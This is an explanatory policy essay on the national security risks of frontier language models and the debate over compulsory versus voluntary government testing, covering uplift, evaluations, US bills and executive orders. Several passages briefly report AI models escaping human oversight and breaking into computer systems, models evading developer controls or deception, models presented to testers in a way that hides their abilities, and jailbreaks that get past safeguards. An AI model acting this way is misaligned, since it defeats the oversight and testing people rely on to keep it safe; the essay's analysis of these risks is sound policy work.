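# National security risks of large language models and the case for government testing

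## What dual-use risk and model testing mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and explain technical work. Policy writers call the most capable ones frontier models. Scientists and programmers use these models every day, but the same models could also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Governments have therefore begun to ask whether someone should check models for this risk before their public release, and who should do it. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded as the US AI Safety Institute, already run such checks.

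### Dual use

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Suppose a biology student's culture of harmless bacteria keeps dying, and the student asks a model why. The model lists the likely causes and suggests a fix. The same advice would help a hospital laboratory, but it would also help someone trying to grow dangerous bacteria, because those cultures die for much the same reasons.

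In software security the overlap is even closer, because a programmer who learns of a flaw can repair it, but an intruder who learns of it first can use it to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision), found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine, of a type that can let attackers take control of a computer. Google was looking for flaws for defensive purposes, but an attacker would have needed the same skill to find this one.

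Developers cannot simply remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because the same knowledge can have beneficial uses. A filter that blocked every mention of a virus, for example, would block most of virology. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that better chemical synthesis may support both medicines and toxic substances, and argues that broad suppression would hold back medicine, public health and defensive research. It concludes that rules should be based on the risk of a particular use, and not only on the scientific field or the words in a question.

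### Which harms count as severe

The debate over government testing is mostly about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It usually leaves out fraud, bias and ordinary crime, for reasons that have little to do with their importance. One successful attack with a biological weapon could kill a great many people, so it would be dangerous to wait for the first incident before acting. Frauds are numerous but mostly small, and police, courts and regulators can learn from the early ones. Another reason is expertise. Information about weapons is closely guarded, and *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, warns that a company may lack the specialists it needs to judge such risks, some of whom work for governments.

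The line between national security risks and other harms from AI is blurry. When the British government renamed its AI institute in February 2025, the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put weapons and cyberattacks within the institute's remit and left out bias and freedom of speech, but it also kept fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said in a statement to the UK Parliament that the institute would not cover bias because other programmes in his department did. In *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, published by The Independent, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, said he was worried to see bias "explicitly cut out" of the institute's scope. The strength of his objection depends on whether the other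 programmes do address bias.

### Uplift

A model that can describe a dangerous procedure has not necessarily made anyone more dangerous, since the same description may sit in a library. What matters is uplift: how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above what they could do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure it against the documents, search engines and everyday software that a determined person already has. In its simplest form the arithmetic is:

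**added harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success**

In a hypothetical example, a thousand people a year attempt some attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success, so one succeeds on average. A model that raises the chance to 0.2% adds one success a year on average. If each success does $50 million of damage, the added harm is $50 million a year. If each success starts an epidemic, the same increase of 0.1 percentage points is catastrophic, so people who worry about biological weapons care about probabilities that would be small enough to ignore in a study of card fraud.

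The answer depends heavily on what attackers could already do. The table also uses invented numbers, and its first three cases all end at 0.2%.

| Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.19% | 0.2% | 0.1 | about 1.05 |
| 0% | 0.2% | 2 | infinite |
| 10% | 11% | 10 | 1.1 |

The model adds almost nothing for someone who already had a 0.19% chance of success, but it accounts for every success by someone who had no chance without it. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to report uplift as the ratio in the last column because it allows comparison between very different tasks, and they treat an infinite ratio as a flag for the highest scrutiny. But the ratio alone can mislead. An increase from 10% to 11% looks trivial as a ratio, yet it produces more extra successes than any other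 case in the table.

"Without the model" could also mean different things. The comparison could be with a person who has an internet connection, last year's models, or an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. By that measure, a new model that only matches a freely downloadable one adds no marginal risk. The measure is sensible for judging a single release, but a long series of models could each add very little to the one before while the total risk rose substantially.

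How much a model helps also depends on the attacker. A state weapons programme has its own experts and probably gains little from a model's instruction. A novice might gain a lot but still fail because they lack equipment or materials. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly says in its guidelines that bad actors may already have tools that suit them better, and that controls on physical materials may affect whether harm occurs more than anything about the model does.

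The formula also simplifies by holding the number of attempts fixed. If an easier path drew in 3,000 people instead of 1,000, each with a 0.2% chance, six would succeed where one did before, and the model would have added five successes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds a separate term for the extra attacks that AI makes possible. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) break the calculation into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, and let AI change all four. A model might let a gang go after richer or better-defended victims, for example, which raises the damage per success. They built nine such calculations for different kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from human experts and from language models playing experts, and they advise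 against using the exact figures for decisions yet. For now, the breakdown is useful because two people who disagree about the total can find out which factor they disagree about.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND used it for any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK institute used it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and that OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant a change between one version of a model and the next. Company policies can also be vague about uplift. Many developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that applies when a model gives "material uplift" to a non-expert who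 wants to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, but the developer never specified how much uplift is material.

### Safeguards and the kinds of test

Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that screen questions and answers, and check who holds an account. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. How dangerous a model is therefore depends on whether its safeguards are working, and testers need to be clear about whether they are measuring it with or without them.

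The easiest test to run is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. Testers put the same questions to each model, often use software to mark the answers, and compare the scores with those of other models or human experts. Benchmarks are quick to repeat, but answering questions about laboratory work is quite different from doing it. The questions may also have appeared in a model's training data, which inflates its score. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cautions that an easy-to-run benchmark may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests don't confirm.

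Red-teaming costs more because it requires scarce specialists, who play the attacker, question the model at length and judge whether its answers would help. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize these exercises because they tend to stop once harmful text appears and rarely test what the same specialist could have done with an ordinary search engine. Without that comparison, red-teaming can show that a model gives dangerous answers but cannot measure uplift.

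For cyberattacks, testers can go further and let the model act. They build a closed, simulated computer network, plant weaknesses in it, give the model the usual tools and see how far it gets. The environment takes work to build, and the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. A low score might mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside groups have reportedly added software around some models and found more cyber ability than pre-release tests had.

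The most expensive way to measure ability is a controlled trial with people, often called an uplift study. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the model or only the ordinary internet, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third arm in which the model works alone, to show whether the people contributed anything. Such trials estimate the difference in the formula directly, but they can take months, and new models may appear before the results do. They are also easy to spoil, because members of the comparison group may secretly use an AI system or the company may update the model halfway through.

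Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, and even research on the subject may conflict with national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They instead use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Using tasks with higher success rates also allows smaller trials. A trial would need roughly 23,500 people in each group to distinguish a 0.1% chance of success from a 0.2% chance at the usual standards of confidence. Trials therefore study steps at which ordinary people succeed fairly often, and someone must then judge what a gain on those steps means for the whole process of making a weapon.

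Other tests check whether a model's safeguards hold. Testers try to jailbreak the model, look for gaps in its filters and see whether account checks catch suspicious customers. These tests have no fixed cost because they last as long as the testers keep trying, and failing to break the safeguards in one week is weak evidence that they would hold for a second. In its January 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute called safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and found few techniques for judging whether they were adequate in real conditions. Users can remove many safeguards from an open-weight model, so what matters is what the model can do without them.

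### Testing, reporting and licensing

People who call for "mandatory testing" can mean different things. A duty to test, on its own, requires a company to examine its model but not to show anyone the results. A duty to report requires the company to tell the government what it has found, which may be very little if it has not tested the model. In government testing, officials get access to the model and run the tests themselves. This can be voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal agency access to major new models before and after release. Under licensing, a company may not release a model until a government approves it.

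A law can combine testing, reporting and government control over releases, or include only some of them. It could require companies to test and report but let them decide when to release their models. It could also let officials test every model without giving them power to act on a bad result. Only licensing requires official approval before every release, and much of the heated argument comes from opponents who mistake milder proposals for licensing.

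### The first US attempt

President Joe Biden created the first American scheme, a duty to report, when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It introduced the legal term "dual-use foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and use of software flaws, and evading human control through deception.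 A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

Nobody can test a model for "high performance at dangerous tasks" before it exists, so the order instead used computing power, which is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>.

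The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, to compel the reports. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the government wrote its testing guidance, a company had to report only the results of whatever relevant tests it had chosen to run. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, noted as the scheme began that companies did not yet have to meet a common standard. He also quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, who said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release. The reporting clause gave officials no power to hold back an unsafe model.

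The scheme lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump rescinded it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House formally notified Congress that March in *House Document 119-28* (2025). In Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, Trump asked developers to submit models for review voluntarily.

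## The case for compulsory government testing

Biden's order let companies choose their own tests, and it gave officials no power to hold back a model that did badly. Advocates of compulsory government testing want a law that closes both gaps. Their argument has six premises:

1. Frontier models materially help people who want to make weapons or attack computer systems.
2. The harm falls mainly on outsiders, and it can exceed anything the developer could ever pay.
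3. Tests can detect the danger.
4. Governments have knowledge and independence that developers lack.
5. Officials must act before release, because a release can be irreversible.
6. Competition makes companies' voluntary promises unreliable.

Releasing an open-weight model is the clearest example of a step that can't be undone, because the developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A company can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back what a user has already learned from it.

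In public, advocates usually argue first that the companies cannot be trusted. "No industry gets to police itself," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In September 2026 a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

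The danger that advocates of testing describe has also widened. In 2024 five senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from the Office of Senator Hassan, was about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 coalition began instead with that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and broke into computer systems. Those incidents are good evidence that companies struggle to control their own models, but much weaker evidence that a model helps a person make a weapon.

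### Harm to outsiders

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. The usual remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. If courts made AI developers pay for all the harm their models did, each developer would weigh that harm against its profits and would have good reason to test carefully without being ordered to. The remedy fails when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay, because the developer goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest.

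The two calculations then come apart:

**the company gains from release if: its profit > chance of disaster × the smaller of (damage, what it can pay)**

**society gains from release if: profit + benefit to customers > chance of disaster × damage**

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. If the release earns the company $3 billion and is worth another $4 billion to customers, the company has an expected gain of $2.5 billion, while society as a whole has an expected loss of $3 billion. Suppose a test would halve the chance of disaster. It would be worth $5 billion to society but only $250 million to the company, so a rational company would refuse to pay more than $250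 million for it.

The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He favoured rules set in advance where those who cause harm could not pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit, and liability where they understood the risk better than a regulator did. AI developers could not pay for an epidemic, and a victim might never learn which model the attacker had used, which favours rules. But developers also know their models far better than any official does, which favours liability, although officials may know more about weapons. The externality argument therefore supports making testing compulsory more strongly than it supports having the government do the testing.

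Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, and so could wider liability. Neither would remove it, because no insurer could cover $10 trillion either.

### The race

A developer that accepts this reasoning may still release early because its rivals might do the same. For example, two companies with similar models might each be deciding whether to spend two months on safety tests. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

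| | B tests first | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases at once** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A does better by releasing its model without testing, whether company B tests (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both release and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both tested. A promise to test does not help much, since each company gains by breaking it. A law that makes both companies test gives each of them 3. An executive can therefore sincerely ask for mandatory testing even if their company would not test unless its competitor also had to.

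However, this conclusion depends on releasing alone being worth 4. If customers punished a company that skipped its tests, releasing alone might be worth only 2, and each company would then want to test if it was sure the other would. They would need a way to check on each other, but not necessarily a law. How well the voluntary accord of September 2026 holds up will depend partly on which situation the companies are in.

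A national law also binds only the companies within its reach, so if they are racing developers in another country, compulsory testing slows only one side. A two-month wait matters little to a country with a one-year lead but a great deal to one with a six-week lead, so people who disagree about the size of the lead will also disagree about the law.

### Which premises are empirical

Four of the premises are mainly factual claims that evidence could overturn: that models help attackers, that tests detect this help, that governments know things developers don't, and that companies break their promises under pressure. The claim about harm to outsiders rests mostly on economics and law, though the size of the possible damage is a factual question. Irreversibility is close to certain for open-weight models, but for a model on a company's servers it depends on whether harm would come before anyone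 noticed the misuse.

Even if all six are true, a law might cost more than it saves. It is worth having only if:

**yearly chance of disaster without testing × chance that testing prevents it × damage > yearly cost of testing and delay**

If testing and delay cost $3 billion a year and testing prevents half of disasters, the law pays for itself when the yearly chance of a disaster doing $10 trillion of damage is above 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. For a disaster doing $10 billion of damage, the chance would have to be above 60%. The case for compulsion therefore rests on the very worst outcomes, whose probability nobody can measure well. This is a problem because anyone can justify almost any delay by imagining a large enough disaster. The benefit also depends on the share of disasters that testing prevents. If tests rarely catch a dangerous model, or officials rarely act on the results,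 the benefit shrinks while the cost stays the same.

### Nuclear materials, pathogens and weapons

Advocates often note that governments already control other dangerous things, such as nuclear material, before anyone can misuse them. In the United States a company needs a licence to hold plutonium, and the reasons resemble those for testing AI, because the harm would fall on outsiders and the state keeps much of the relevant knowledge secret. But plutonium is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody knows the equivalent quantity for a model, and anyone who has a model's parameters can easily copy them. The analogy fits the specialised chips used in training better than it fits the models, because chips are physical objects that officials can count.

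Dangerous pathogens are a closer comparison to AI models. They have legitimate uses, they multiply, and even a small escaped sample can cause serious harm. American laboratories must register with the government before they handle certain germs and toxins, and the FBI screens the people who have access. The rules allow the research but control who does it, which is roughly what advocates of compulsory testing want for AI. However, the regulators work from a list of organisms they already know to be dangerous, while a new model's abilities are unknown until someone tests it. A few hundred laboratories handle listed pathogens, whereas millions of people may use a model within days of its release. Holding copies of models could also expose governments to misuse by their own staff. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

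Weapons procurement is a precedent for testing the AI models a government buys, but not for the broader testing that people who cite it want. The Pentagon tests a major weapon under realistic conditions before full production, using its own experts and requirements. It can insist on this because it is the customer. A government could likewise refuse to buy untested AI models, but that would give it no control over sales to anyone else. The tests also have different aims, since weapons testers check whether a missile does what the contract specifies, while model testers look for abilities that no one asked for.

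### The argument in American bills

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Hawley said that the technology's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported" (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and so has secret expertise that companies lack. The bill would cover any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same number as in Biden's order. The department could propose a better definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, so the threshold might stay fixed long after more efficient training methods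 had made it obsolete.

Developers would have to take part in testing and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Officials would run classified tests, with attackers as skilled as a "sophisticated malicious actor", and give each developer a report on the results. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company with sales of $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, could afford the minimum fine.

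The bill does not let the department block a model that fails. Officials would instead use the results to draft a permanent system of oversight for Congress within 360 days, possibly including licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This design would suit someone who thinks testing is promising but unproven. Chemical Facility Security News was more critical in its *Review* (2025) of the bill. It called the duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to grow into an active one. It also noted that the bill provides no new money, a serious weakness in a plan that depends on scarce experts.

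Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed in July 2026 to make the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, responsible for testing. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the NSA a model's parameters at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed available. The bill's text (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model almost exactly as Biden's order did, by its performance on dangerous tasks, but sets no threshold for the number of computing operations. A company would therefore need to know how dangerous its model was to know whether it had to submit the model for testing.

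A later Senate bill would have given the government 45 days of access. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it on 29 September 2026. The weeks beyond Warner's 21 days would help red-teamers and people who build simulated networks far more than people who run benchmarks. Neither period is long enough for a typical uplift study, so officials would still have to rely on earlier research or the developer's own trials.

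Another Senate draft went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

The strongest proposal for government testers is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, from Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, as Targeted News Service recorded, a discussion draft on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary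 could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The rival MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to private auditors.

Covering internal use closes a gap in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A model used only inside the company can still escape its controls or be stolen. The draft SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That power goes well beyond testing, and none of the six premises directly supports it.

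The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This addresses the externality directly, at least for models that act on their own. A criminal's deliberate use of a model is a harder case, because the criminal intended the result.

Most of the bill's duties would begin 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, but for the first year and a half would have to use it without the evaluators whose findings are supposed to justify it. A shorter delay would force the government to hire those evaluators and write the standards in a hurry.

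### The companies' proposals

The September coalition brought together groups that seldom work together, including Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits, but did not insist that government staff run the tests. They also wanted states to remain free to go further.

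OpenAI had made its own request a week earlier. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the details: common protocols for testing and independent assessment, incident reports, stronger cybersecurity, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Companies would also have to evaluate a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before deploying it. An earlier OpenAI blueprint would have made CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

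Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress in October. Politico obtained it, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

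Those figures are low compared with the disasters that advocates fear. The "imminent" requirement is harder to meet. A model that slightly raised every would-be attacker's chance of success could be extremely dangerous, yet officials might never be able to point to an attack that was about to happen.

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The two companies now accept compulsory testing, but they have been less definite about whether government employees should do it.

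### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large companies can profit from expensive rules because those rules hurt small rivals more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million. Stanciuc similarly says of OpenAI that a company asking for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind.

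The simplest reply is that the rules would apply only to frontier models, and a company that can afford to train one can probably afford to have it tested. That argument works for now, but it would weaken under a fixed threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which smaller companies will reach as computing gets cheaper. Another reply is that Consumer Reports and Public Citizen have no AI models to protect, and they want stricter rules than the companies do. Amodei's motives also have no bearing on whether models help attackers or whether tests can detect that help.

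The charge is stronger against particular clauses. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety in exchange for the federal rules, according to the commentary *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. A company that helped write a weak federal law could then escape a stronger one in California. The coalition rejected that trade, and the SAFE AI Act would leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

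The risk of capture is also a reason to prefer government evaluators to auditors paid by the companies, though government evaluators would not be guaranteed to stay independent either. People who work every day in a company's offices may come to share its views or hope for a job there. Partly for this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants to seven years at each plant. AI companies pay far more than governments do, so the temptation would probably be stronger for AI evaluators.

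### China's compulsory filing system

China already makes companies undergo security checks. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an official filing for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most chatbots. The provider tests its service or hires someone to do so, then files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which also runs its own checks. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

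The tests mainly cover what a chatbot says. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial misconduct. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. A general clause calls for providers to watch for the use of AI to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons, but the standard sets no score for either.

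China's experience shows that a government can run compulsory checks on hundreds of services without stopping their release. It offers little evidence on whether such checks would catch a model that helps attackers. Refusal tests measure a model's safeguards rather than its abilities, and the Interim Measures do not cover research that a company keeps from the public.

Officials who control releases can use that power to police political speech. An American law with vague grounds for blocking a model would let a later administration block one whose political answers it disliked. Anthropic's short list of permitted grounds would make that harder, but it would also stop officials from acting on a danger the list left out.

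## The case for voluntary testing by security agencies

The Trump administration also wants officials to examine powerful models before release, but only if the companies agree. The administration and its allies accept that the danger is real and that security agencies are well placed to judge it. They oppose mandatory testing because they think it would slow American developers in a race with China, and because agencies that cooperate with companies can change their methods faster than Congress can change a law.

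Both concerns appear in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but warns that advanced AI also brings "new national security considerations". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying on 29 September, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." He described the competition with China as a race with a winner, a loser and no second place. The same day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive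 order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### Would compulsion be slower?

Voluntary testing can delay a release as much as compulsory testing. Trump's order asks companies for up to 30 days of access, while Senator Warner's compulsory bill would require at least 21, so a company that cooperated fully with the president could wait longer than one that did the minimum under Warner's bill. Trump's claim that the United States is "leading by a lot" also weakens the argument that delays would help China catch up, since a delay matters less when the lead is large.

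The administration's case is stronger if the worry is how officials would use a power to delay models. An official who clears a model that later causes a disaster will take the blame, but few people will notice if a harmless model is kept waiting, so officials with that power would probably keep asking for more time. In a voluntary system, a company can withdraw if it thinks the testers are stalling. This gives the testers a reason to be quick, but it also lets a company withdraw because they are about to find a problem.

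Voluntary testing might also make companies more candid, because a developer has less to fear from showing officials a worrying result if they can't use it to block a release. The power to block releases gives developers an incentive to test carelessly or to give officials a version of the model that hides its abilities. But without that power, officials may learn more about a dangerous model and be unable to stop its release.

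The administration's strongest argument is that voluntary cooperation adapts faster than legislation. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a testing system, and they met the deadline, whereas most of the draft SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. The NSA director can also change the order's threshold without a vote in Congress, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require. But a president can cancel an executive order just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's.

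### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order puts three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role.

These agencies first had to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks and defence, and then set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order contains no public definition of the term, such as one based on a number of computing operations. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

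A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order requires this access to include protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against cyberattacks and misuse by insiders. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The order does not specify who can be a partner, but it describes the purpose as promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

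Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March, and the NSA director determines that it passes the threshold. Officials study it until 31 March. A power company and a large bank then get access and use the model to find flaws in their own software, which they repair before the public release on 1 May. An attacker who uses the model in May finds fewer flaws to exploit.

The order does not guarantee that this will happen. "Up to" 30 days could mean two days. The period also ends at the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum gap between that and public release. A developer could give a few partners access on Monday and everyone else on Tuesday. The order also does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming. They could ask the company to wait or to add safeguards, but section 3 gives them no power to require either.

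Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what agencies can do under section 3, but they keep the powers that other laws give them. Later in June the government used export controls against Anthropic's models, and critics have since said that the voluntary system amounts to licensing in practice.

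### A test for cyber abilities only

The order's test covers only cyber abilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. Biden's order had also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Early access for defenders makes more sense for software than for biology. A bank can repair a flaw in a few weeks, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days. That may explain why the order pairs government testing with trusted partners, but it is a poor reason to leave biological weapons out of the tests, because officials could still warn a developer that its safeguards were too weak.

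Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April also helps to explain the focus. Anthropic described the model as very good at finding security flaws, and UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026) reported that the announcement had heightened the government's interest in AI security. Anthropic at first let only selected companies use Mythos, for defensive work, so it had already tried something like the trusted-partner stage before the order called for it.

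### The draft that Trump shelved

Trump nearly signed the order twelve days earlier. The White House had invited leading AI executives to a ceremony, but on 21 May he abruptly called it off because of his own concerns about the policy, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

The delay seems to have changed little. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both described the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The larger known change cut the time for testing. Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) that earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access. Thirty days is too short for a small uplift study, though 90 might have been enough.

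### CAISI's agreements with companies

Voluntary government testing began before the order. The agreements that give CAISI early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models date from August 2024, when Biden was president, and the Trump administration kept them. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. UPI, citing Politico, reported that the two older agreements had been renegotiated to fit Trump's policies.

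CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, so companies will hand over models even when the law does not require it. The number does not show how often an evaluation changed a release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

CAISI's remit also includes biological and chemical weapons, so its agreements may cover dangers that the order's benchmark does not. But these agreements are also voluntary.

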